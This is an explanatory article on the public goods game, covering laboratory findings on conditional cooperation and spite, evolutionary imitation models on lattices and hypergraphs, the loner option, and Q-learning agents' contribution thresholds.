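| What players saw after each round | Number of groups | Fall in giving per round | Groups with a significant decline |
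|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 points | 24% |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points | 65% |

Giving fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only the others' contributions. This comparison isn't conclusive, because players who saw only their earnings could have worked out what the others gave. Showing players both made giving fall about 1.5 points per round faster than showing them only the others' contributions. This result is more telling, because anyone who understands the game can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings too should make no difference.

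The players also made one decision before the main game and one after it in a group with three computers that chose at random. The instructions made clear that nobody else could benefit from a contribution. Yet 82 per cent of players gave something before the main game, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment, close to the roughly 47 per cent that players gave to real people a few minutes later. After the main game, the average fell to between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the condition, and it fell most for players who had seen their earnings.

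At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should let their contribution depend on what the others give. Only 25 per cent correctly said no. Of the 568 people they asked about motives, 54 per cent said they had wanted as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent equal outcomes, 12 per cent to help the group and 6 per cent to earn more than the others.

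The experiment gives good evidence that learning from one's own earnings speeds up the decline, but weaker evidence that seeing other people's contributions doesn't matter. Seeing them sped up the decline by an estimated 0.9 points per round, with a margin of error that runs from slowing it by about half a point to speeding it up by more than two points. The group that saw nothing was also the smallest.

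Confusion about the payoffs does not fully explain why people give to computers. Of the 153 people who correctly answered the question about a money-maximising player, 105 had given something to the computers before the main game, and 75 still did so afterwards. Some of this giving may be habit, or a reluctance to choose zero.

The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from experiments in which people state in advance how they would respond to the others' average contribution. Gächter and colleagues used this method to compare giving with taking. Typically, about half say they would give more if the others gave more, and 20 to 30 per cent say they would give nothing whatever the others gave.

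Burton-Chellew and Guérin think that such answers may measure understanding instead of motives. In their survey, 53 per cent of people said that a money-maximiser should take the others' contributions into account, and 25 per cent said that a money-maximiser should not. These shares resemble the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free-riders. Somebody who mistakes the game for one with a threshold, where a contribution pays only if enough other people contribute, would match the others out of self-interest. But the shares come from different groups of people, so their resemblance doesn't show that the individuals who match others are the ones who misunderstand the game.

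Most of the students Gächter and colleagues questioned did know that a money-maximiser should give nothing if the other three gave everything. The two results are compatible, because someone thinking of a threshold game would also say that giving is pointless when everybody else has given everything, and so would answer this narrower question correctly for the wrong reason.

Other experiments show that people pay attention to what others give. Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015), in *Human cooperation in groups*, found that a large majority of participants responded to how unevenly the others in their group contributed, though in quite different ways. In the two-week games that Pereda and colleagues ran, the contributions of about 37 per cent of players rose and fell with the group's average, while those of more than half showed no relation to the average or to the most common choices.

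Pereda and colleagues also varied how players saw the others' contributions. Some saw only the average, and others saw only how many people had given each amount. In the second version, players split into a camp that gave everything and a camp that gave nothing, already distinct by the sixth day, but the group's average contribution barely changed. Social information can therefore have a large effect on individuals and almost none on the group average, which is what Burton-Chellew and Guérin measured.

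Raising r̂ above 1 also tests the confusion explanation. Players who want money but make mistakes should then give too little, just as they give too much when r̂ is below 1.

### Holding back when giving pays

Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, had Japanese students play the game with r̂ below and above 1. Each group of seven played ten rounds with r̂ at 0.7 and ten with r̂ at 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and each player received 10 units in every round. Half of the groups started with the low return and half with the high one. The instructions avoided words such as "contribution", "public" and "group", and players could look up their earnings in a printed table.

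In *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (2007), Saijo, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai and compared them with the Japanese students, who had played in 1991. The table shows average contributions out of 10.

| Players and order | Given when r̂ = 0.7 | Given when r̂ = 1.43 | Held back when r̂ = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, low return first | 1.76 | 7.55 | 2.45 |
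| Japan, high return first | 2.16 | 5.83 | 4.17 |
| China, low return first | 4.08 | 8.96 | 1.04 |
| China, high return first | 3.57 | 7.43 | 2.57 |

Raising r̂ above 1 sharply increased giving in every case, so players did react to the change in the dominant strategy. But the Japanese players withheld more when giving was profitable than they gave when it was not. This surprised Saijo and Nakamura, because generosity can explain the giving but not the withholding. They concluded that some players cared more about their rank in the group than about their own earnings.

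Holding back improves a player's rank because a free-rider earns more than a contributor in the same group, whatever the value of r̂. If all seven players give 10 with r̂ at 1.43, each earns 100. If one keeps the 10 units, that player earns about 95.7 and the other six earn 85.7 each, so the player gives up 4.3 units to finish 10 ahead. Saijo and Nakamura call this choice between earning more and ranking higher the *spite dilemma*. It disappears when r̂ is below 1, because giving nothing then both earns the most and ranks highest.

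Saijo and colleagues support this reading with a regression in which Japanese players who gave 6 units or less at the high return did not give more when others had given more. The test is weak because it selects players by the size of the contributions it is trying to explain. The estimate for the Chinese players was somewhat larger, though not statistically significant, so the regression hardly shows that only the Japanese were spiteful. A questionnaire offers better evidence about the Chinese players. More than half of the Shanghai students had noticed that they could get ahead of the others by giving less, but they chose to earn more money.

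Mistakes could also explain part of what the Japanese players held back, since players lost less by a mistake at the high return. In the payoff tables that the Shanghai players used, a player lost 9 points for each unit given at r̂ = 0.7, but only about 5 for each unit held back at r̂ = 1.43. Players who are careless when little is at stake would therefore make larger mistakes when r̂ is above 1 than when it is below 1, even if they had no wish to beat the others.

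Players in other countries showed little sign of spite. Saijo and colleagues report that Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman used the same design in Canada in 2001 and did not find it. In Shanghai, players held back less than they gave, in both orders. Saijo and colleagues suggest that Western influence on young Chinese people since the economic reforms of 1979 may explain the difference from Japan, but the experiment did not test this. The Japanese and Shanghai sessions were also 15 years apart. The statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each average in the table comes from only four groups.

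*A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2000) reports a larger comparison in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. Players in groups of four divided nine tokens between a private and a public account. In each of ten rounds they made ten of these decisions side by side, each with a different private return, and the experimenters then drew one decision at random for payment.

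In the main version, r̂ was above 1 in two of the ten decisions and between 1/N and 1 in six. In the remaining two, it was so low that a contribution reduced the group's total earnings, and players gave extremely little. The table shows the results for the other eight.

| Country | Tokens held back when r̂ was above 1 | Tokens given when r̂ was below 1 but the group gained |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11% | 22% |
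| Netherlands | 6% | 28% |
| Spain | 3% | 16% |
| United States | 13% | 23% |

Players in Japan held back slightly less than players in the United States, but none of the differences between countries was statistically significant. In the 1991 sessions, Japanese players had held back between 25 and 42 per cent of their units, apparently out of spite, but this did not happen again. This may be because players in the four-country study saw all ten returns side by side, which makes it easier to notice where giving becomes profitable.

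The comparison also tests whether people give only by mistake. In an additional version in Japan and the Netherlands, Brandts and colleagues set the returns so that mistakes cost the same on both sides of 1. If players gave only by mistake, they should have given as much below 1 as they held back above it. Instead, they gave 36 per cent of their tokens below 1 and held back 9 per cent above it, so the researchers concluded that confusion cannot be the only reason for giving.

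One explanation for the decline is that conditional cooperators are disappointed by the others. In the main version, when the reduced synergy factor was below 1, giving fell from 30 per cent of tokens in the first round to 16 per cent in the tenth. Players gave no more when they stayed in the same group than when they changed groups every round, which suggests that they were not giving to build goodwill. When the factor was above 1, however, the share of tokens that players held back also fell over the ten rounds, from 13 to 7 per cent. Players who were learning to make money would have changed in this way on both sides of 1.

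Saijo and colleagues' data fit neither explanation of change over time very well. Giving did not rise significantly over the ten rounds in either country when the return was above 1, and it fell significantly below 1 only among the Chinese players who had started with the high return. But players gave about 1.5 units more at the high return if they had already played the game with the low one. Perhaps the experience taught them how the game worked, or perhaps the high return looked better after the low one.

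Wardil, Silva and da Silva (2019), in *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found a similar contrast effect in the other direction. They alternated rounds with r = 2, where r̂ was below 1, and rounds with r = 6, where it was above 1. Players gave less in the r = 2 rounds than a control group that played only such rounds, although Wardil and colleagues had expected that the r = 6 rounds might encourage cooperation in the others. The players' written accounts suggest that the better rounds made the ordinary ones look like bad investments. Even with r = 6, a large share of players gave less than everything, although most belonged to a cluster of high contributors.

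### How much of the giving is generosity?

The correct choice for a money-maximising player is always at one end of the scale, so every mistake moves the average towards the middle. A player who picks a number from 0 to 10 at random gives 5 on average, which looks half generous when r̂ is 0.7 and half spiteful when r̂ is 1.43. Reluctance to choose extremes has the same effect. A positive average contribution when r̂ is below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that anybody wanted to help.

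Generous players have no reason to hold back when the reduced synergy factor is above 1, so the amount they hold back there is a rough measure of such mistakes. Subtracting it from what players give when the factor is below 1 gives an estimate of generosity. The estimate is about 27 per cent of the tokens in the version of Brandts and colleagues' experiment with equally costly mistakes. For the Shanghai players, it is about 30 per cent of the endowment when the low return came first and 10 per cent when the high return came first. For the Japanese players of 1991, it is negative in both orders.

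These figures are reliable only if mistakes are equally large on both sides of 1 and nobody is spiteful. Spiteful players hold back on both sides, which lowers the estimate twice, so some players may be generous even when the estimate is negative. The estimate also falls when mistakes cost players less above 1 than below it, as in the sessions that followed Saijo and Nakamura's design.

A systematic error toward giving would raise the estimate of generosity. A player who believes that giving always pays when others give would give too much when the reduced synergy factor is below 1 and the right amount when it is above 1, so the whole error would remain in the estimate after the subtraction. Brandts and colleagues could rule out random and careless mistakes, but not this kind of misunderstanding.

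When players give to computers, no other people benefit, but any such misunderstanding remains. In the first round, Burton-Chellew and Guérin's players gave 41 per cent to computers and about 47 per cent to people, which leaves only about 6 percentage points for generosity. Brandts and colleagues found 27 points, but differences between the experiments could account for some of the gap. Brandts and colleagues used higher values of r̂, at which people give more, and their players had two practice rounds and saw the ten returns side by side. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's players faced the computers first, with no earnings to learn from, and some may have treated the computers as they would have treated people.

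## What happens when strategies spread by imitation instead of calculation?

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players do not reason about payoffs. Each player has a strategy, here cooperating or defecting, and a strategy that earns more becomes more common because others copy it or, in biology, because its carriers have more offspring. Cooperation therefore spreads when cooperators earn more on average than defectors, whereas a calculating player cooperates when doing so raises their own payoff. In a large population whose groups form at random, the threshold for both is r̂ = 1. In a small population, copying can spread defection even when r̂ is above 1, and among neighbours it can sustain cooperation even when r̂ is below 1.

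### The replicator equation

In a large well-mixed population, chance alone decides who plays with whom. Let x be the share of cooperators. Whatever a player's own strategy, an average of (N − 1)x of the other N − 1 group members cooperate, so the average payoffs are:

- for a cooperator: r̂ × ((N − 1)x + 1) − 1
- for a defector: r̂ × (N − 1)x

Cooperators therefore earn r̂ − 1 more than defectors, however common either strategy is.

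Now suppose that players occasionally pick somebody at random and, if that person earned more, copy their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Nothing changes unless the two have different strategies, and such pairs come up in proportion to x(1 − x). The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r̂ − 1)

This is the *replicator equation* for the linear public goods game. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) uses the same copying rule to connect imitation with the equation. In the equation's usual form, each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Here a cooperator's payoff minus the average is (1 − x)(r̂ − 1), which gives the same equation.

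Cooperation spreads when r̂ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If everybody has the same strategy, there is nothing else to copy and x does not change. But full cooperation is unstable when r̂ is below 1, because a single defector earns more than the rest and others copy the defector.

The threshold is the same as for a self-interested player who calculates, but cooperation changes gradually. If half the population cooperates at the start and r̂ is 0.5, the share of cooperators falls to about 8 per cent after five units of time and below 1 per cent after ten. If r̂ is 0.99, the share is still above 47 per cent after ten units, whereas a calculating player would stop contributing at once.

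Each player who imitates switches to a strategy that was earning more, yet the population's average payoff falls. That average is (r − 1)x, where x is the fraction of players who cooperate. In groups of four with r = 2, it is 0.5 when half the players cooperate, and it falls to zero as cooperation disappears.

### Why small populations need a higher return

A contribution also helps the contributor's rivals. In a population of M players, someone who adds a unit to the pool gains r̂ − 1, and each of the N − 1 other group members gains r̂. Averaged over all M − 1 other players, the rivals' gain is r̂ × (N − 1)/(M − 1). It hardly matters in a population of a million, but in a small one it can exceed what the contributor gained. Cooperators earn more on average than defectors only if r̂ − 1 is the larger of the two, which requires

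r > N(M − 1)/(M − N)

| Players in the population (M), groups of 4 | r must exceed | r̂ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no value is enough | no value is enough |
| 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 4.125 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 4.012 | 1.003 |

When eight players play in random groups of four with r = 6, r̂ is 1.5 and each player earns more by contributing. If seven cooperate and one defects, the defector averages 4.5 per game and the cooperators 4.36. The defector would earn 5 by cooperating, so a calculating player would switch. Imitators see only that the defector earns more than the cooperators, so they tend to copy the defector. If they all end up defecting, everyone earns nothing.

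Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, derive the same threshold for imitators who make mistakes. Their players usually copy better earners, sometimes copy worse ones, and occasionally switch strategy at random. These random switches are so rare that the population almost always consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, and the threshold is the value of r at which it spends equal time in each state.

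Just above the threshold, cooperation has only a slight edge in this model, which assumes that payoffs influence copying weakly. With 100 players in groups of five, the threshold is about r = 5.2. When the strength of that influence is 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues used in one set of simulations, their formula gives cooperators 54 per cent of the population in the long run at r = 6 and 44 per cent at r = 4.

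They also let r depend on how many people in the group contribute, and found that only its value in a fully cooperating group affects which strategy does better in the long run. On its way from full defection to full cooperation, the population passes through every mixture of the two strategies. Over all these mixtures, a cooperator and a defector are equally likely to receive a share from a group with, for example, three contributors out of five, so that share cancels when we compare the strategies. Only cooperators receive a share from a group of five contributors, so that share does not cancel. A calculating player has to consider the return at each number of contributors.

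### When everyone shares one pool

If M = N, the whole population plays a single game, so every defector earns more than every cooperator, as in any single group. Foster, Knight and Krapohl prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) that under these conditions cooperators cannot make up more than half of the population in the long run, even when r is above N.

The proof covers two standard copying rules. In the *Moran process*, a randomly chosen player takes the strategy of a player picked with a probability that rises with earnings. In *Fermi imitation*, a player compares earnings with one other randomly chosen player and copies that player with a probability that rises smoothly with how much more that player earns. Both rules include random switches that favour neither strategy.

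The argument compares each process with one in which everybody earns the same, so that neither strategy has an advantage and each makes up half of the population on average. The real payoffs make each copying step more likely to favour defection, so cooperation cannot average more than half. Under Fermi imitation, r does not matter, because copying depends on the difference between two players' earnings and the pool adds the same amount to both.

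Foster and colleagues also calculated the long-run outcome for 28,000 combinations of settings under each rule, with two to eight players and r as high as 1.5N. Cooperation never exceeded one half, and simulations with up to 100 players gave the same result.

Cooperation does pass one half at r = N if players look at their own prospects instead of at other people's earnings. Under *introspection*, a player compares the current payoff with what the other choice would have paid, and usually picks the better one. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, give an exact formula for the result. When every player contributes one unit and there are no random switches, each cooperates with probability

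1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − r̂)))

Here β measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. With β = 2, the probability is 27 per cent at r̂ = 0.5, 50 per cent at r̂ = 1 and 73 per cent at r̂ = 1.5. The other players' choices do not appear in the formula, just as they did not affect the dominant strategy.

The ceiling of one half depends on both imitation and the single shared pool. Wang and colleagues also model players who use Fermi imitation, but these players meet in small groups drawn from a larger population. A cooperator in a group with many cooperators can therefore earn more than a defector in a group with few, and cooperation rises above one half once r is high enough.

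This also explains why some papers report that cooperation can never survive in a well-mixed population while others give a threshold of r = N. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, compare a cooperator and a defector in the same group. The cooperator always earns 1 less than the defector, so cooperation dies out at every r. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) reports that cooperators die out when every player's group is the whole population, but that they win above r = N when players draw new partners from the whole population at each step.

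### Clusters on a lattice

People and animals often deal with the same neighbours again and again. A common model of this is a square *lattice*, a grid on which each player has four fixed neighbours. Each player forms a group of N = 5 with those neighbours, so everybody belongs to five groups, their own and one centred on each neighbour. A player's payoff is the total from all five games.

Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, describe the usual copying rule. The computer repeatedly picks a player and one of that player's neighbours, and one copies the other with probability

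1 / (1 + e^((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K))

K is the noise level. With K = 0.5, the value used in the study, a player copies a neighbour who earned 1 more about 88 per cent of the time and one who earned 1 less about 12 per cent of the time.

Cooperators survive on this lattice only if r is above 3.74 (r̂ ≈ 0.75), and they eliminate defectors if r is above 5.49 (r̂ ≈ 1.10). Between these two thresholds, both strategies persist indefinitely, which cannot happen in the linear game in a large well-mixed population. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) uses r = 3.74 as the benchmark separating harsh conditions for cooperation from lenient ones.

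Cooperators can survive below r̂ = 1 because copying spreads a strategy to adjacent players, which creates clusters. Cooperators inside a cluster mostly share their pools with other cooperators. The table gives payoffs over five games with r = 4 and r̂ = 0.8.

| Position on the lattice | Cooperator's payoff | Neighbouring defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors | −1 | 1.6 |
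| A straight border between a large block of cooperators and a large block of defectors | 9.4 | 5.6 |

A lone cooperator does badly, but cooperators on a straight border earn more than the defectors opposite whenever r exceeds about 2.3. Real borders are ragged, however, and cooperators do worse at the corners. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, calculate that cooperators need r above 5 at a step in the border. The simulated threshold of 3.74 lies between these two values.

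Local copying also helps defectors survive. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4r, and each neighbour earns 4.6r − 5, so the defector does better until r reaches about 8.3. When a neighbour copies the defector, each reduces what the other earns from their shared pools, and their advantage shrinks. This helps explain why defectors last until r̂ is 1.10, past the point where contributing becomes the more profitable choice.

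The thresholds depend on the noise level, which Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) varied on several kinds of lattice in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. In groups of five on the square lattice, cooperators survive at lower r̂ as noise falls towards zero. When players instead meet their neighbours in pairs, cooperators do best at an intermediate noise level, and the threshold returns to r̂ = 1 at both extremes. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to indirect links, since two players who are not neighbours can still belong to the same group of five. They also found that cooperators can survive at a lower r̂ in groups of five than in pairs, but that defectors die out only at a slightly higher r̂.

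Takiguchi and Nemoto found exact thresholds for the two extremes of noise on a random network where each player has four neighbours. Players in their model earn payoffs only from the group centred on themselves, so these thresholds are not strictly comparable with those for the lattice.

| Setting (groups of five) | Cooperators first survive at r̂ of | Defectors die out at r̂ of |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, K = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
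| Random network, no noise | 0.5 | never |
| Random network, very high noise | 1 | 1 |

With very high noise, players copy almost regardless of payoff, and the network no longer helps cooperators. Without noise, defectors survive however large r is. A lone defector always earns 1 more than its cooperating neighbours, so one of them eventually copies it. If r is above 5, each defector in the resulting pair earns less than the neighbouring cooperators, so one of the two soon switches to cooperation. The remaining defection moves around the network, with one or two players defecting at a time.

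The threshold falls much further if cooperators contribute only when enough others in the group are willing to. Szolnoki and Perc added such conditional cooperators, and the most cautious type, which requires all four others to be willing, eliminated defectors even at r = 1.05, where r̂ is only 0.21. These players withhold their contributions at the edge of a cluster, so neighbouring defectors have nothing to exploit, while the players in the interior contribute and earn a profit.

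### Players who belong to several groups

On a lattice, the groups come from links between pairs of players. A *hypergraph* is a network whose links can each join a whole group, so it records group membership directly. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on random hypergraphs with groups of two to five players. At each step, a random player compared their average earnings with those of the top earner in one of their groups, and copied that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap.

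When the hypergraph had just enough links to connect everybody, cooperators survived at values of r̂ below 1, and the threshold for their survival was lower in larger groups. As the researchers added links, the threshold rose towards 1 for every group size. A sparse hypergraph has nearly isolated regions where cooperators can flourish out of reach of most defectors, and additional links connect these regions to the rest. Cooperators in sparse hypergraphs do better when groups are larger because connecting everybody then takes a smaller fraction of all possible groups.

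Having a few players with very many memberships had a similar effect to extra links. The more unequally memberships were distributed, the closer the threshold came to 1. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that simulations on ordinary networks had found the opposite.

Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, give a formula for the same pattern. If every player belongs to d groups of equal size, cooperation is favoured when

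r̂ > d/(d + 1)

In one model of imitation, a randomly chosen player copies the strategy of someone in the same groups, and is slightly more likely to copy a player who earns more. Cooperation is favoured if a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than it would if payoffs had no effect. This happens when the reduced synergy factor is above 0.67 for players in two groups, 0.8 for players in four and 0.99 for players in a hundred.

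Cooperating in d groups costs d and returns d × r̂ from the player's own contributions. Because players copy those near them, a cooperator also has, on average, one more cooperating partner than a defector, which adds another r̂. Cooperators therefore earn more when (d + 1) × r̂ exceeds d, which gives the formula. As d grows, the extra partner matters less, so the threshold for r̂ approaches 1.

For groups formed from the neighbours on an ordinary network, Guo and colleagues cite the condition r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3), where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, r must be above 3.57, or r̂ above 0.71. This is close to the 0.75 found on the square lattice, although the copying rules differ.

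### When synergy depends on group size

So far r has been the same for all groups, but a larger team may be more or less productive per contribution than a small one. When players belong to groups of different sizes, the result for a well-mixed population still holds if we replace r̂ with its average over a player's groups. Cooperation spreads if that average is above 1.

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let the multiplier grow as a power of group size g, so that r = α × g^β. If β = 1, r̂ equals α in every group. If β = 2, r̂ is higher in larger groups. Suppose players in this second case play half their games in pairs and half in groups of five. The threshold is then α = 0.286, so r̂ is 0.57 in pairs and 1.43 in groups of five. Cooperators lose money on their own contributions in pairs and make it back in the larger groups. In simulations of 35 different mixtures of group sizes, the thresholds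 agreed well with this calculation and were only slightly lower when there were few links.

On networks with few links per player, cooperation also depends on which groups have the high returns. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, placed about 5,000 players on random networks with six neighbours on average. They compared a uniform multiplier with one that rose with group size up to eleven members, keeping the average over all groups the same. When the rise was steepest, a group of three had 4 per cent of the full multiplier and a group of seven had 36 per cent. Cooperators then survived at an average multiplier little more than half as large as the uniform multiplier they needed.

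With a uniform multiplier, small groups cooperate most and large groups are most vulnerable to defectors. Giving large groups a higher multiplier strengthens cooperation where it is weakest, while small groups still keep some cooperation with a lower one. When Lee and colleagues gave small groups the higher multiplier instead, cooperation rose slightly at low average returns and fell at higher ones.

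Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to estimate from real data how synergy depends on group size. They used a century of articles from thirteen American Physical Society journals, treating each article as a public goods game among its authors, who all get the same credit however much work they did. They made two assumptions:

- Scientists choose team sizes according to the benefit they expect, so r̂ for each size is proportional to the share of an author's papers written in teams of that size.
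- Cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, so the average r̂ is 1.

If 20 per cent of an author's papers have two authors, 50 per cent have three and 30 per cent have four, the two assumptions give r̂ values of 0.53, 1.32 and 0.79. In the real data, r̂ was highest for teams of three in *Physical Review Letters*, teams of five in *Physical Review Applied* and single authors in the society's oldest journal. The researchers interpret the rise and fall of r̂ with team size as a balance between the benefits of having more people and the effort of coordinating them.

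These figures restate how common each team size is, and they measure synergy only if the first assumption holds. If teams of three were common because of funding rules or the size of laboratories, the method would still give them a high synergy value. The data also do not record who did less than a fair share of the work. Because the assumptions guarantee that r̂ is at least 1 for the most common team size, the method could never show that the typical team faces a social dilemma.

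### The option of staying out

In every version so far, players had to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues added a third strategy for *loners*, who stay out of the game and receive a small fixed income, σ (sigma). This is more than defectors earn among themselves (0) but less than cooperators earn among themselves (r − 1). As before, a random sample of N people gets an invitation to play, but only the S people who take part share the pool. A player left without partners also receives σ.

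None of the three strategies can stay dominant. When most people cooperate, defectors earn the most, and when most people defect, loners do. When most people are loners, the few who take part play in small groups, and a contributor's return is r/S instead of r/N. With r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 per unit contributed in a group of five and 1.5 in a pair. Cooperation becomes profitable again, and the cycle restarts. Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, but cooperators earn more on average across all groups, as in the example of Simpson's paradox with three groups of four.

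With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the payoff formulas of Hauert and colleagues imply that cooperators earn more than defectors once about 46 per cent of the population stays out. Under the replicator equation, the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners cycle endlessly around a balance point where 46 per cent are loners and the rest are split equally between cooperators and defectors. These are also the average shares over time.

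Lasting cycles of this kind require r above 2 because the smallest possible group is a pair. Below that, each unit contributed returns less than 1 to the contributor even in a pair. Most of the population then stays out most of the time, with occasional short bursts of cooperation.

The option to abstain rescues cooperation but doesn't raise average payoffs in the long run. Averaged over a cycle, each strategy earns σ, the same as players would have had without the game. Hauert and colleagues named the mechanism after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

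The cycles depend partly on how players revise their strategies. If they always copy a randomly chosen player who earns more, a simulated population of 5,000 keeps cycling steadily. If they switch to whichever strategy is currently best, all three strategies settle at fixed shares. Hauert (2005) reports in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski confirmed the cycles in a 2003 experiment.

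Loners also help cooperators on a lattice. Hauert and colleagues used groups of nine, a player and the eight surrounding players, and set σ at 1. Cooperators survived only above about r = 3.9 (r̂ = 0.43) when everyone had to play, but at any r above 2 (r̂ = 0.22) when players could stay out. Above r = 4.17, loners died out because taking part always gave a higher payoff. At the lowest values of r that sustained cooperation, however, the population's average payoff was below σ, so people would have done better without the game.

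## What do reinforcement learners and language models do in the game?

An imitator copies other players who earn more. A *reinforcement learner* is a program that tries different choices itself and repeats those that earned it high payoffs. A learner that considers only its own immediate payoffs should stop contributing when the reduced synergy factor r̂ is below 1. One that also tracks what other players did and gives weight to future payoffs can keep contributing at values of r̂ not far above one half. Language models, which give their choices as text, vary much more. In one experiment, some gave almost everything and others gave little under the same rules.

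### How Q-learning works

*Q-learning* is a common form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish, called a *state*, and a column for each choice. Each cell holds an estimate of what that choice will earn in that state, now and later. In every round, the program goes through four steps:

1. It identifies its current state, such as "most of my neighbours contributed last time".
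2. It picks the choice with the highest estimate in that row. Occasionally, at a rate ε (epsilon), it picks at random instead, which lets it explore.
3. It receives its payoff and observes the new state.
4. It updates the estimate for the choice it made.

The update rule is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the new state)

The *learning rate* α (alpha) sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) sets how much future payoffs count.

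Suppose r̂ = 0.7, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the current row has an estimate of 0.5 for contributing and 0.6 for keeping the unit. The program keeps the unit, one other player contributes, and the payoff is 0.7. If the state does not change, the best estimate in the new state is 0.6, so the estimate for keeping becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6), or 0.664. The estimate for contributing stays at 0.5 until the program contributes in this state.

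### Why a short-sighted learner free-rides

A program with one state and a discount factor of zero has two estimates, each a running average of the payoffs from one choice. If the others' average contribution stays steady, the estimate for keeping the unit ends up higher by 1 − r̂, the net cost of contributing. The program therefore learns to keep the unit, which is the dominant strategy, without knowing the rules.

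Raising the discount factor does not help this program. It has only one state, so the update adds the same future value to its estimates for both choices.

Other players may be learning at the same time, which makes learning less smooth. A choice that the program has not tried for a while can keep a high estimate from when the others gave more, so the program tries it again and corrects the estimate. Once everybody free-rides, however, keeping yields 0 and contributing yields r̂ − 1, which is a loss.

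Foster and colleagues let players have different multipliers and contribute different amounts, and the same threshold applies. Players who compare only their own payoffs, and whose random switches favour neither choice, contribute most of the time if and only if their own multiplier exceeds N.

### How foresight can sustain contributing

A learner that can see the results of the last round can base its choice on them, which allows players to take turns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, studied groups of five in which each learner tracks whether it contributed in the last round and how many of the other four did, which gives ten states.

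They found that two habits compete when cooperation is about to emerge. In the first, nobody contributes and everybody earns 0. In the second, a player contributes after a round in which somebody else did, then keeps the unit while somebody else contributes, and so on. The player's payoffs alternate between r̂ − 1 and r̂. The loss comes first and the gain one round later, so taking turns is worthwhile when

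r̂ − 1 + γ × r̂ > 0, or r̂ > 1/(1 + γ)

| Discount factor γ | r̂ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |

For a learner that ignores the future, the threshold is again 1. Random exploration raises the threshold because it interrupts the turn-taking. To account for this, Li and colleagues multiply γ by the chance that none of the other four players departs from its preferred choice. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.531 when ε is 0.01 and 0.577 when ε is 0.1.

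They tested the formula in simulations in which each player on a square lattice starts a game with its four neighbours and learns only from the game it started. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, cooperation appeared at r̂ ≈ 0.534, close to the calculated value. Among imitators on the same network, cooperation required r̂ ≈ 0.96.

Cooperation rose steeply a second time at r̂ ≈ 0.803. Between the two thresholds it stayed at a medium level, and groups with high and low contributions alternated across the lattice in a chessboard pattern. The players whose own groups received the most contributions gave the least. The chessboard pattern raised overall cooperation between the thresholds but held it back above the second one, where the pattern broke up.

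The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues and the abstract of Li and colleagues' paper describe both transitions as abrupt. But the analysis in Li and colleagues' paper finds that the first is continuous, meaning that cooperation grows from zero without a jump.

### Imitation, Q-learning and staying out

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, compared three versions of the game on a lattice of 10,000 players in groups of five. Each Q-learner saw only whether more than half, exactly half or fewer than half of its four neighbours contributed. In the third version, players could also stay out for a fixed income of 1.

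| Version | Cooperation appears at r of | r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 0.66 |
| Q-learning with the option to stay out | 2.02 | 0.40 |

The last threshold is close to the lowest possible. When everyone in a group contributes, each member earns r − 1, which is more than the income from staying out only if r is above 2.

The advantage of Q-learning over imitation depends on the imitation rule. The imitators here needed an r̂ of 0.92, but those in the lattice simulations described earlier survived at 0.75, much closer to the Q-learners' 0.66.

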